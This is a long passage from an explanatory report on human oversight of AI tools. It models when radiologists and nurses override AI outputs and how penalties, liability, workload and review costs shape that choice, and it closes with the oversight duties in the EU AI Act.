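With L = 100, W = 20 and c = 5, the threshold is 25/120, or 21%. If the hospital marks radiologists down for overriding, and she counts this as a further cost of 30, the threshold rises to 55/120, or 46%. She then no longer overrides the system on a scan that she thinks has a 40% chance of showing a bleed. Her authority and her skill at reading scans are unchanged, but she exercises less control.

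If she is as good as radiologist A, with a d′ of 2.12, and reviews 500 doubtful scans of which the tool has wrongly cleared 100, the penalty has these effects:

| | No penalty | Penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error at which she overrides | 21% | 46% |
| Errors caught (of 100) | 85 | 69 |
| Right results overridden (of 400) | 56 | 20 |
| Override rate | 28% | 18% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 |

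A test that reported only d′ would miss the change completely.

For scans that the tool flags, the harms are reversed. Accepting a false flag might do harm of 20 and rejecting a real bleed harm of 100, so the threshold for rejecting a flag is 105/120, or 88%. With the penalty, the threshold would be 135/120, which is more than 100%, so she would never reject a flag, even one she knew to be false. Overriding is never worthwhile for her if it would harm her more than the error would harm everyone else. A moderate penalty can therefore stop people from correcting small errors, although they would still step in to prevent a disaster.

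Nobody does this calculation in the moment, and people differ in how they weigh their own trouble against harm to a stranger. The rule is more useful for working out whether a burden makes people more or less likely to intervene than for predicting exactly when they will.

### The effort of checking

The radiologist also has to look at a scan before she can judge how likely an error is. Suppose she would otherwise accept the result, and a check costs her k and always reveals the truth. Checking is worthwhile if the tool's error rate is above k/(L − c). With k = 2, that threshold is 2.1%. The penalty of 30 raises it to 3.1%, because finding an error is worth less to her if she will be penalised for correcting it. Penalising overrides can therefore discourage people from checking results as well as from overriding them.

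*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was easy, an explanation of the AI's answer did not change how often participants accepted wrong answers. They accepted fewer in hard mazes, where the explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze alone. They also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to follow or when a correct answer earned them more money. The last study measured the monetary value participants placed on explanations, which was higher when the explanation was simpler or the maze harder.

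Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that accepting wrong answers is partly a strategic choice rather than an inevitable bias, so designers could reduce it by making answers easier to check. The finding also suggests that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

Time pressure makes it harder to spare a minute for checking. In Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, 316 people spent 20 minutes solving logic puzzles to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. Under time pressure, people relied too much on the AI more often when they saw its recommendation before making their own decision than in the other conditions. This difference did not appear without time pressure. An earlier experiment with 159 people used a timer only part of the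 time, and those who had worked under it behaved much the same after it was removed. If this also happens at work, staff at a hospital that drops a quota may not return to careful checking right away.

People often choose an easier check rather than no check at all. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of the experiment's participants used at least one fact-checking tool on a chatbot's answers. Some still accepted answers unchecked, and some checked an answer by asking the same chatbot.

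### Six levels of intervention

Carrying out an intervention may take thought, even after the person has decided to step in. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) grades interventions by mental effort. The paper treats interventions as temporary, with the system resuming afterwards, and counts a permanent change as reconfiguration.

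| Level | What the person does | Example with a continuous process | Example with separate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system or rejects its output | Stops automatic parking until a group of children has passed | Holds back one order until a storm is over |
| 2 | Takes over, or changes this one decision | Drives through a construction site herself | Changes the quantity in one order |
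| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for now | Lowers the car's speed through a scenic landscape | Enters a rule that certain goods no longer get priority |
| 4 | Changes something to see what happens | Raises an alarm threshold to see whether a heating alarm was needed | Has a route planner avoid one road to see if rush-hour deliveries speed up |
| 5 | Sets a change for a future period or type of case | Cuts back garden watering for several days | Delays certain orders until a supplier updates its warranties |
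| 6 | Changes linked processes and allows for side effects | Delays several appliances until there is solar power again | Holds an order until a court rules, although other deliveries depend on it |

The effort is mainly planning. Someone who pauses the parking only has to decide when to resume. At level 4 she has to watch the result and revise her plan, and at level 5 she may not see the result for days. Herrmann derived the order of the levels from a psychological theory of how people regulate their actions, but did not test that order. The lower levels also overlap. Herrmann puts entering data about an emergency into a warehouse system at level 2, although changing data defines level 3.

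The levels leave out some of the largest burdens of intervening. The scheme places setting a goal and getting one's bearings before the intervention, so an hour spent discovering that a flag is false doesn't raise the level. The scale also leaves out the need for permission and the consequences of intervening. Rejecting a flag is level 1 even if the radiologist has to wake a senior colleague to do it. Hospitals can use the levels to compare two screens, but not to estimate the total burden of an override.

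### Pressure at work

Nurses have described getting lower performance scores for going against a system's advice. Seven current and former call-centre nurses at the American health company Kaiser Permanente spoke to reporters for The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026). They said that when nurses spent more than 15 minutes on a call, managers routinely criticised them or summoned them to evaluation meetings. Pa Vue, a nurse who has attended such meetings as a union representative, has seen nurses get lower scores for following their professional opinion instead of the software's recommendations.

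Kaiser said it did not use average call length to assess performance, and it declined to answer questions about how it uses AI to evaluate nurses. The nurses' union was about to negotiate a new contract, and AI was likely to be an issue, so both sides had a reason to present the facts in their own favour. Personnel records could settle the matter if they showed how nurses were scored after an override.

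Intervening can also mean confronting a colleague. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how a sepsis alert led a charge nurse to order intravenous fluids for a woman with very low blood pressure. Adam Hart, an experienced nurse at her bedside, saw that she had a dialysis catheter and feared that the fluids would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor overheard them and ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. A newer nurse with no doctor nearby might have given the fluids.

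Needing someone else's approval adds a step to intervening. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that nurses at UC Davis Medical Center could not question a sepsis model's results without a doctor's approval. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, the hospital said that the steps after an alert were recommended but not required, that a nurse who disagreed should use her judgement and contact the doctor, and that it disciplined no one for an override unless the override was blatantly against standards of care. In both accounts the nurse has to reach a doctor, which may take a minute or much longer.

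In a union survey that Healthcare Brew also cites, 40% of responding nurses said they could not override algorithms' predictions about patient outcomes. They were describing a lack of authority rather than a cost of intervening, but the two can be hard for a nurse to tell apart. In the opening story of Wells and Park (2026), *AI Comes for Nursing*, a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, spends a week looking for anyone able to override the scheduling system. Somebody at her hospital may have had that authority, but it didn't help her if she couldn't find them.

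The social psychologist Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that productivity targets and hierarchy can make deferring to a system a rational choice. The threshold rule supports this. But most of the workplace evidence consists of individual accounts, many from union members, and it cannot show how common such penalties are or how many overrides they prevent.

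### What jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

Legal exposure is easier to study because researchers can give people an imaginary lawsuit and vary one detail. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one of the two cases they were given, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when the AI also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI found the bleed but the radiologist disagreed.

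When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist from a half to a third.

Mock jurors were also less likely to fault a radiologist who read the scan twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up from March 2026 with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI always flagged the bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand without the AI. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI can therefore lower her legal risk, but doing so takes more work.

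In both experiments the radiologist had missed something, so they provide only limited evidence about overriding in general. A legal penalty for wrongly rejecting a flag adds to W, while a penalty for wrongly accepting a clear result adds to L. If each penalty is 30, the threshold for rejecting a flag rises from 88% to 90%, but the threshold for overriding a clear result falls from 21% to 17%. The fear of being sued over a missed bleed pushes the radiologist towards treating every doubtful scan as a bleed, whether or not the AI agrees. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, points out that patients then face anxiety and further tests.

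Other experiments have separated the effect of the doctor's treatment from the effect of the AI's advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely on medical experts instead of juries. The patient had ovarian cancer and received either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

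| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of disagreeing with the AI. Americans rated doctors who disagreed 0.42 points lower, whichever dose they gave. German doctors rated them 0.76 points lower when the dose was nonstandard, but the 0.24-point drop for a standard dose was not significant. German adults rated them significantly lower only when the dose was standard.

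The differences are modest, and even the lowest average was above the middle of the scale. Tacconelli and colleagues stress that they used one simplified story in which harm had always occurred. But in all three groups, the lowest ratings went to doctors who overrode standard advice, which meant departing from normal care as well as contradicting the AI.

Fear of liability may affect behaviour even when the risk is small, but not everyone shares it. In the interviews for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 3 of 20 participants worried about the legal implications of not following an AI's recommendation, and 2 thought AI could help by documenting the reasons for a decision.

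### Three months of oversight work

Dull or apparently pointless work is also a burden, and short experiments are poorly suited to detecting it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and write feedback on its behaviour. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

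They judged the work by five characteristics: whether it is stimulating, gives a sense of mastery, allows autonomy, connects people and is tolerable. These come from a framework that Faas and colleagues developed after their earlier workshops on AI grading. Autonomy and workload were mostly fine. But tutors called the task boring and "like a chore", and one complained that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Tutors also felt cut off from the students and didn't know whether their feedback changed anything.

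In week 9 the researchers added features to the interface that let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students and receive comments on their feedback. They also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback. Tutors liked filtering because it let them pick more interesting conversations, and sharing because it gave them a sense of community. Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors. But tutors still didn't know whether their individual interventions mattered, and they disagreed about how the assistant ought to behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot fix either problem, because people have to act on the feedback and decide what counts as good behaviour.

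Under the threshold rule, an overseer who doubts that her intervention will work needs to be much surer of an error before she intervenes. If she thinks the intervention has a chance e of taking effect, she still bears all of c, and the threshold becomes (c/e + W)/(L + W). In the first example, a radiologist who thinks her overrides have a one-in-ten chance of changing anything would need to be 58% sure of an error before acting, instead of 21%. Telling overseers what happened after they intervened could therefore achieve as much as making interventions easier.

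Eight tutors are too few for statistical tests, and they used the new interface for only about three weeks. The study looked at how tutors experienced the work but did not measure how many of the assistant's errors they caught. Five conversations a week is a light load, so the study's finding that the work was tolerable may not apply to someone who reviews 150 outputs a night.

There is little direct evidence on how much of a burden it is to give written reasons, but one tutor wanted to rate most answers with a thumbs up or down and write something only where needed. A hospital could easily let its radiologists do the same.

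### Putting numbers on the costs

No single unit covers all these costs, but an organisation can record each of them:

| Cost | What to record | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Minutes per output, sources consulted, ratings of mental workload | Whether the check could have revealed the error |
| The intervention itself | Steps, screens and approvals needed, waiting time, Herrmann's level | How hard each step is for a tired person |
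| Pressure at work | Scores, complaints and discipline after overrides and after acceptances | Disapproval that nobody writes down |
| Legal exposure | Claims, settlements, mock jurors' verdicts | What overseers believe the risk to be |
| Dull or pointless work | Repeated questionnaires, share of interventions that changed something | People who have already left the job |

*Alignment Debt* (2025) measures checking by asking people whether they verify an AI's output and how many sources they consult. Both answers are easy to collect, but someone who consults three unreliable sources would look more careful than someone who consults one reliable source.

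A clean disciplinary record can mean that staff are free to override the system without penalty, or that they are all too afraid of the penalty to try. An anonymous survey asking staff what they think would happen to them if they overrode the system can help distinguish the two.

An organisation can also estimate the total cost from behaviour. Before each decision, it asks an overseer how likely she thinks an error is, and it then finds the probability t at which she starts to override. Rearranging the rule gives c = t(L + W) − W. With the earlier values of L and W, an overseer who starts at 46% behaves as if overriding cost her about 35. The estimate is only as accurate as the values of L and W, and it assumes that her stated probabilities are honest and reasonably accurate.

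### Useful friction

Intervening should not always be made as easy as possible, because careless interventions do harm. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off their emergency brake assistant when cars merging in front of them keep triggering it, then sometimes forget to switch it back on. A radiologist who doesn't care about the patients waiting in the queue would ignore W and override at a 5% chance of error. Requiring a form that costs her 16 would raise her threshold to the correct level, 21%.

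But everyone has to fill in the same form. A careful colleague who already takes W into account would go from 21% to 34% and miss errors she used to catch. In the example of the 500 scans, the penalty of 30 raises the total harm and effort, excluding the penalty itself, from about 3,320 to 3,990, because 16 more bleeds go untreated. A manager might well still call the penalty a success, because it cuts wrongful overrides from 56 to 20.

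Designers can also add friction to accepting an output. If accepting takes as much paperwork as overriding, the paperwork cancels out and the threshold falls to W/(L + W), or 17%. Some designs make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises evidence that this reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that such designs have also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers. For the trucks, Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the brake assistant for a set time, after which it turns back on automatically. This limits the harm from a careless override without making a justified one more difficult.

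California's lawmakers faced the same trade-off with AB 2575, a bill to protect health workers from retaliation for overriding or following an AI tool. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, it would also have stopped a company from escaping liability by blaming a worker for failing to override. An objection raised at a committee meeting of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) was that the bill might shield employees from professional accountability. An amendment then limited the protection to retaliation based "solely" on the override or reliance, and left the worker's duty to meet the standard of care in place. That seems sensible, since workers could disagree with the tool without being punished for it but would still be accountable for careless work. The governor vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026 (Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical judgment in the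 law*, 2026). He signed another, AB 1979, which the union National Nurses United says preserves professionals' ability to use their own judgement.

A hospital could test whether its form is useful by not requiring it on randomly chosen shifts and planting the same mix of wrong and right results on every shift. If the form deters only careless overrides, the false-alarm rate will be higher on shifts without it and the catch rate will be the same. If the catch rate is also higher on those shifts, the form has been stopping people from correcting errors, and the hospital has to decide whether preventing false alarms is worth missing more bleeds.

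## What does human review cost the organisation?

A hospital that makes it easier for radiologists to intervene still has to pay for the hours they spend checking, and each case an automated tool sends them adds to the cost. Several papers from 2026 give formulas for this cost, mostly to help companies decide how much of a job an AI agent may do unattended.

### A price for each step

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, treat office work as a Markov model, in which a case moves from state to state with probabilities that depend only on its current state. In some states the agent acts alone, and in others it escalates, which means that it hands the step to a person. The expected cost of a case is

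m × steps + (r − m) × escalated steps + λ × uncaught errors

where m is the price of a step the agent does alone, r is the price of an escalated step, and λ is the penalty for each mistake in a step that nobody checks. The number of escalated steps is the average number of times a case visits a state that requires escalation.

Suppose an agent processes each invoice in five steps. A step costs $1 if the agent does it alone and $10 if it escalates to a human, and an uncaught error costs $50. If the agent escalates two steps and gets each of the other three wrong 10% of the time, an invoice costs an average of 3 + 20 + 15 = $38. The company then lets the agent do one of the escalated steps alone, a hard one that it gets wrong half the time. Errors rise from 0.3 to 0.8 per invoice, and the average cost becomes 4 + 10 + 40 = $54. Halving the number of reviewed steps therefore adds $16 to the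 average cost of an invoice.

Pal and Bhattacharya tried the model on a multinational's log of 251,734 purchasing cases. They simulated an agent that learned from the earlier 80% of cases and then, in the rest, always took the most common next step. It escalated if the log had too few examples of a state, if too much money was at stake, or if what usually happened next was too uncertain, as measured by entropy. Raising the entropy limit gave the agent more freedom:

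| Entropy limit | Escalated steps per case | Accuracy of unattended steps | Cases without an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 68.4% | 55.6% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 63.7% | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 61.5% | 45.2% |

These cases had about 5.5 decisions each, so raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 bits avoids 0.76 escalations per case and adds about 0.39 errors. This saves money only if an error costs less than about twice the extra cost of escalating a step. Pal and Bhattacharya give no prices, so their results don't show which limit is cheapest. They counted escalations for a simulated agent and treated any departure from what the company did next as an error, even a harmless one. They also assumed that people get every escalated step right.

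### Equal accuracy, unequal review

A company needs less review if it can tell which cases need it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the system searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states how confident it is. The hospital accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. The result is

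reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The researchers used half of the cases to find the threshold that required the least review, aiming five percentage points above the target to leave a margin. They used the other half to test whether reliability was above the target.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. The published figures imply that about 84% of the Sonnet 5 answers the policy accepted without review were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's, even though the policy accepted more answers from Sonnet 5.

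The exact gap depends partly on luck. Each system outputs only certain confidence values, so the threshold can move only in jumps, and both systems overshot the target, reaching an estimated 82.8% and 85.6%. Two other systems had identical accuracy, but the one with the better confidence signal needed far more review (61.9% compared with 33.9%) because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by so much. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

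The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of these cases right, but no clinician reviewed any of them. The amount of review needed depends heavily on that 90% figure, because reviewing a case raises reliability only by the difference between the reviewer's success rate and the agent's. Suppose an agent is right in 72.5% of all cases but in only 60% of those it is least sure of, and the target is 81% overall. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time add an average of 0.30 correct answers per case reviewed, so they have to review 28% of all cases. If they are right only 80% of the time, they add 0.20 and have to review 43%.

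Chatrath and colleagues repeated their analysis with the lower success rate:

| Share of cases people review | Reviewers right 90% of the time | Reviewers right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 76% target | 39.2% | 68.8% |
| Sonnet 5, 76% target | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| Average over all systems and targets | 53.0% | 76.3% |

With the weaker reviewers, 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target sent every case to a person, so the agent saved no review. Some of the increase comes from the five-point margin. Sonnet 5's original threshold would have passed the final test if reviewers were right at least 67.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4's needed 80.5%. These break-even figures are probably the most useful output of the method, because a hospital can compare its own clinicians' accuracy with them. It should measure that accuracy on the cases the agent is unsure of, which may be harder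 than average.

The researchers measured the agents' accuracy and confidence but assumed that the reviewers would succeed, and they did not measure how long a review takes or what it costs. The share of cases reviewed is a poor substitute for cost. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which covers content moderation, a better way of choosing what to escalate reduced one model's escalations from 331 to 148 and its expected cost from $132 to $38. With another model, on a different dataset, escalations fell by a larger proportion, from 90 to 20, but the expected cost fell only from $51 to $40.

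### Review and rework

El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a way to estimate the cost of software that agents write. It adds up the price of running the AI model, the price of infrastructure and the price of people's time, which has two parts for each task:

review = number of reviews × hours per review × hourly wage

rework = share of outputs rejected × hours of rework per rejection × hourly wage

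In El-Ramly's first example, an agent adds a simple form field. A ten-minute review at $30 an hour costs $5.01. Reviewers reject 15% of such outputs and spend 20 minutes on each rejection, which adds an average of $1.50 per output. Running the model costs $0.38. In the second example, an agent builds a complex feature, and a one-hour review at $50 an hour costs $50. Reviewers reject 45% of these outputs and spend three hours on each rejection, which adds an average of $67.50. Running the model costs $35.48. Excluding infrastructure, human work accounts for 94% of the total cost in the first example and 77% in the second.

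El-Ramly assumed all of these figures and has not yet tested the model on a real project. The result depends heavily on the wage. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), which estimates the cost of reviewing nuclear licence applications, uses $250 an hour, based on the American regulator's official rate of $318 and an estimated $200 for the applicant's staff. At $250 an hour, people's time on the complex feature would cost $588 instead of $117.50.

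Some measurements suggest that checking takes a lot of effort. El-Ramly cites a study by Alaswad and colleagues in which 22 developers completed 110 tasks with AI help. The study identified validation and correction as the main driver of effort. However, on its own, a conventional estimate of task size explained 72% of the variation in effort, and adding measures of how people worked with the AI raised this only to 80%.

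A company that judged its reviewers by these two terms would favour careless ones. A reviewer who glances at the complex feature for five minutes and never rejects anything costs $4 instead of $117.50. This model has no term for the errors she lets through, which λ covers in the Markov model.

### When taking over pays

Taking control of a moving machine has a cost of its own, because the person has to switch her attention and the transition can be risky. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, work out when that cost is worth paying. Let h be the cost of taking over and p the probability that the person follows through. She pays h in either case but gets the benefit of human control only with probability p, so trying to take over pays when human control would save at least

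h / p

If h is 0.3, the saving must be at least 0.43 when p is 0.7, but at least 1 when p is 0.3. In the same way, an individual who doubts that an override will take effect has a higher threshold for intervening.

The machine can also offer to hand over, which costs a further amount a but always works. Taking over without such an offer is the cheapest option only if the saving is between h/p and a/(1 − p), which is possible only if p is at least h/(h + a). With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, p has to be at least 0.6. If people follow through less often than that, designers would do better to have the machine offer to hand over.

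Banik and Hovakimyan tested their rule on a simulated drone descending to a set altitude. They chose all the costs themselves and used a second control program in place of a human.

| Who controls the drone | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Switching by their rule | 40.5 |
| Always the human | 43.2 |
| Always the automation | 45.6 |
| The human whenever the drone is too far off target | 55.3 |

The last strategy did worse than never switching, even though it seems sensible. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that this was because it switched unnecessarily. But it switched about half as often as their own rule (0.92 times per flight compared with 1.8), so bad timing is a likelier explanation.

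Using the rule with real people requires an estimate of p. The proposed method is to count how often the operator overrides the automation while it is in control and hasn't asked for help. Like an override rate, this count depends on how often the automation goes wrong.

### Delay, stoppages and harmful reviews

None of these four models charges for the time that cases spend waiting for a reviewer. Suppose a hospital runs 24 clinical audits an hour, and the one clinician on duty needs six minutes on average for a review, so she can do ten an hour. If cases arrive at random and review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), the average time from escalation to decision is

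1 / (reviews she can do per hour − cases arriving per hour)

With Sonnet 5, about 7.1 cases an hour need review, and each takes 21 minutes on average, including the wait. With GPT-5.4, 9.4 cases an hour need review, and each takes 101 minutes. A third more cases to review makes each one take almost five times as long. If reviewers are right only 80% of the time and 68.8% of GPT-5.4's cases need review, 16.5 cases arrive for review every hour and the queue never stops growing.

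Queueing models can estimate the cost of this delay. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assigns a fixed cost to each escalated task, plus an hourly waiting cost that grows at least in proportion to the length of the queue. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates software teams in which escalations that people can't resolve in one work period carry over to the next. The agents also escalate more often as technical debt (shortcuts in the code that make later work harder) builds up. If a team can resolve 20 escalations per period and its agents raise 24, the backlog reaches 40 after ten periods even if the rate stays constant, and adding more agents would only make it grow faster.

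Stopping the whole system can cost far more than reviewing one case. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025), which draws on interviews with ten managers, lists responses that range from isolating or overriding single cases to shutting the system down completely. A pause takes the least mental effort on Herrmann's scale, but it may cost the organisation the most.

Suppose the brain-scan tool normally receives 24 scans an hour and can process 30. After a two-hour stop, 48 scans are waiting. The tool reduces the backlog by six scans an hour, so clearing it takes another eight hours, and the patients' waits add up to about 240 hours. The hospital can reduce these delays if its radiologists can still read scans without the tool. Some businesses lose the work altogether, because a customer who can't place an order may go elsewhere. A manager who has to answer for such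 losses will hesitate to stop the system, which limits how much control people have in practice.

Reviewers also change some correct answers to wrong ones, as the count of harmful overrides shows. The Markov model leaves this out because its reviewers are always right. If reviewers get one in ten escalated steps wrong, the invoice with two such steps costs $48 instead of $38. In READY, the reviewers' success rate would include these errors if somebody measured it. Review can therefore make results worse for some cases. Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time in the half of the cases where it was most confident, so if the hospital paid reviewers who are right 80% of the time to check that half, its reliability would fall.

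### How volume changes the quality of review

All four models assume that the amount of review people have to do doesn't affect its quality. *Queue & AI* (2026) drops this assumption. Its reviewer weighs the loss from a missed error against the value of her time, which rises with the number of other tasks waiting. She skips cases whose risk is below a threshold and, among the rest, spends longer on those that seem riskier. When the queue grows, she raises the threshold and spends less time on each review.

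Suppose each minute of review halves the chance that an error goes unnoticed, and each unnoticed error costs the organisation $1,000.

| Cost of a minute of her time | She skips cases with a risk below | Time on a case with a 10% risk | Catch rate for such cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | 1% | 3.3 minutes | 90% |
| $28 | 4% | 1.3 minutes | 60% |

The reviewer is equally competent and conscientious in both rows, but she catches fewer errors in the second because spending longer on one case delays more of the others.

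If this is right, a company that plans its staffing as READY does could get caught in a loop. It assumes reviewers will be right 90% of the time and works out that they must review 39% of cases. If that workload lowers their success rate to 80%, the required share rises to 69%, which lowers their success rate further. A plan is consistent only if reviewers can achieve the assumed success rate at the volume the plan gives them.

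*Queue & AI* is a model, and the experimental evidence is less straightforward. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the effect of time pressure depended on when people saw the AI's recommendation, so the effect of a heavy workload may also depend on the interface. The Cigna doctors' 1.2-second denials show how brief review can become at high volume, but not how many errors it then misses. A hospital would need to test its own staff at 10, 20 and 30 cases an hour to find out how many errors they catch at each speed.

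### Control at a stated volume, time limit and budget

A catch rate is therefore incomplete without the number of cases per hour, the time limit for a decision and the money spent. As with agents, only errors caught by a deadline should count. A false flag has to be caught before the treatment team acts on it.

Suppose a hospital pays $150 an hour for a radiologist to review flags, of which a fifth are wrong, and tests her at two volumes:

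| | 15 flags an hour | 30 flags an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags per hour | 3 | 6 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |
| Share of catches made in time | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong flags caught in time | 72% | 30% |
| Number caught in time per hour | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Cost per error caught in time | $69 | $83 |

These numbers are invented, but a hospital could measure real ones by planting wrong flags and randomly varying the load between sessions. It should test the heaviest loads in a simulation, because an overloaded radiologist could miss real bleeds. It should also record how often radiologists reject correct flags at each load, since they might do so more when hurried.

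In this example, sending her twice as many flags reduces even the number of errors she catches per hour. A hospital that expects 30 flags an hour could pay for a second radiologist, and together they would catch 4.3 errors an hour in time, at $69 per error. If it can afford only one, it has to choose which 15 flags she sees and admit that nobody is checking the rest.

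## What do laws and official guides ask to be shown?

The main European and British rules on human oversight mostly regulate what an overseer must be able to do and who may do the job. They don't set a minimum share of a system's errors that overseers must catch. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed, and its strictest requirements are for "high-risk" systems, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

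### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, lists five things the overseer must be able to do.

| Point in Article 14(4) | The overseer must be able to | With the brain-scan tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | The radiologist knows that the tool mistakes calcium for blood, and can see if it stops receiving scans |
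| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output too much | She knows that she may start confirming flags out of habit |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows what the tool's probability means |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can reject a flag or read the scan without the tool |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt the tool without losing the scans in its queue |

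The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and enabling them doesn't ensure that the radiologist uses them. The article requires effective oversight but contains no measure of effectiveness. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) found that the draft law gave little guidance on how to make oversight effective, and the final text gives little more.

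An extra rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Suppose each person rejects 80% of false matches and 10% of true ones. If their judgements are independent, the pair rejects 96% of false matches but also 19% of true ones. The second check adds much less if the second person sees the first one's answer and tends to agree with it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate there under EU or national law.

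The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not specify how much competence is necessary or how to establish it, and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

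Six months of logs may not be enough to measure oversight. A radiologist who reviewed 150 flags every night would review about 27,000 in that time. If one in a thousand were wrong, the logs would contain only about 27 errors, but estimating the catch rate with reasonable precision requires about 96.

### Later dates and a weaker literacy duty

Neither article applies yet. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them without changing their wording. It took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The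 brain-scan tool would probably be in the second group, as a medical device.

For systems on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk requirements apply only if the design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that buys its tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without either article applying, provided the vendor doesn't significantly change the design.

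The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit some requirements, including Article 14, for products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. This power does not cover Article 26, so hospitals would still have to assign competent people even if medical-device rules replaced part of the provider's duty.

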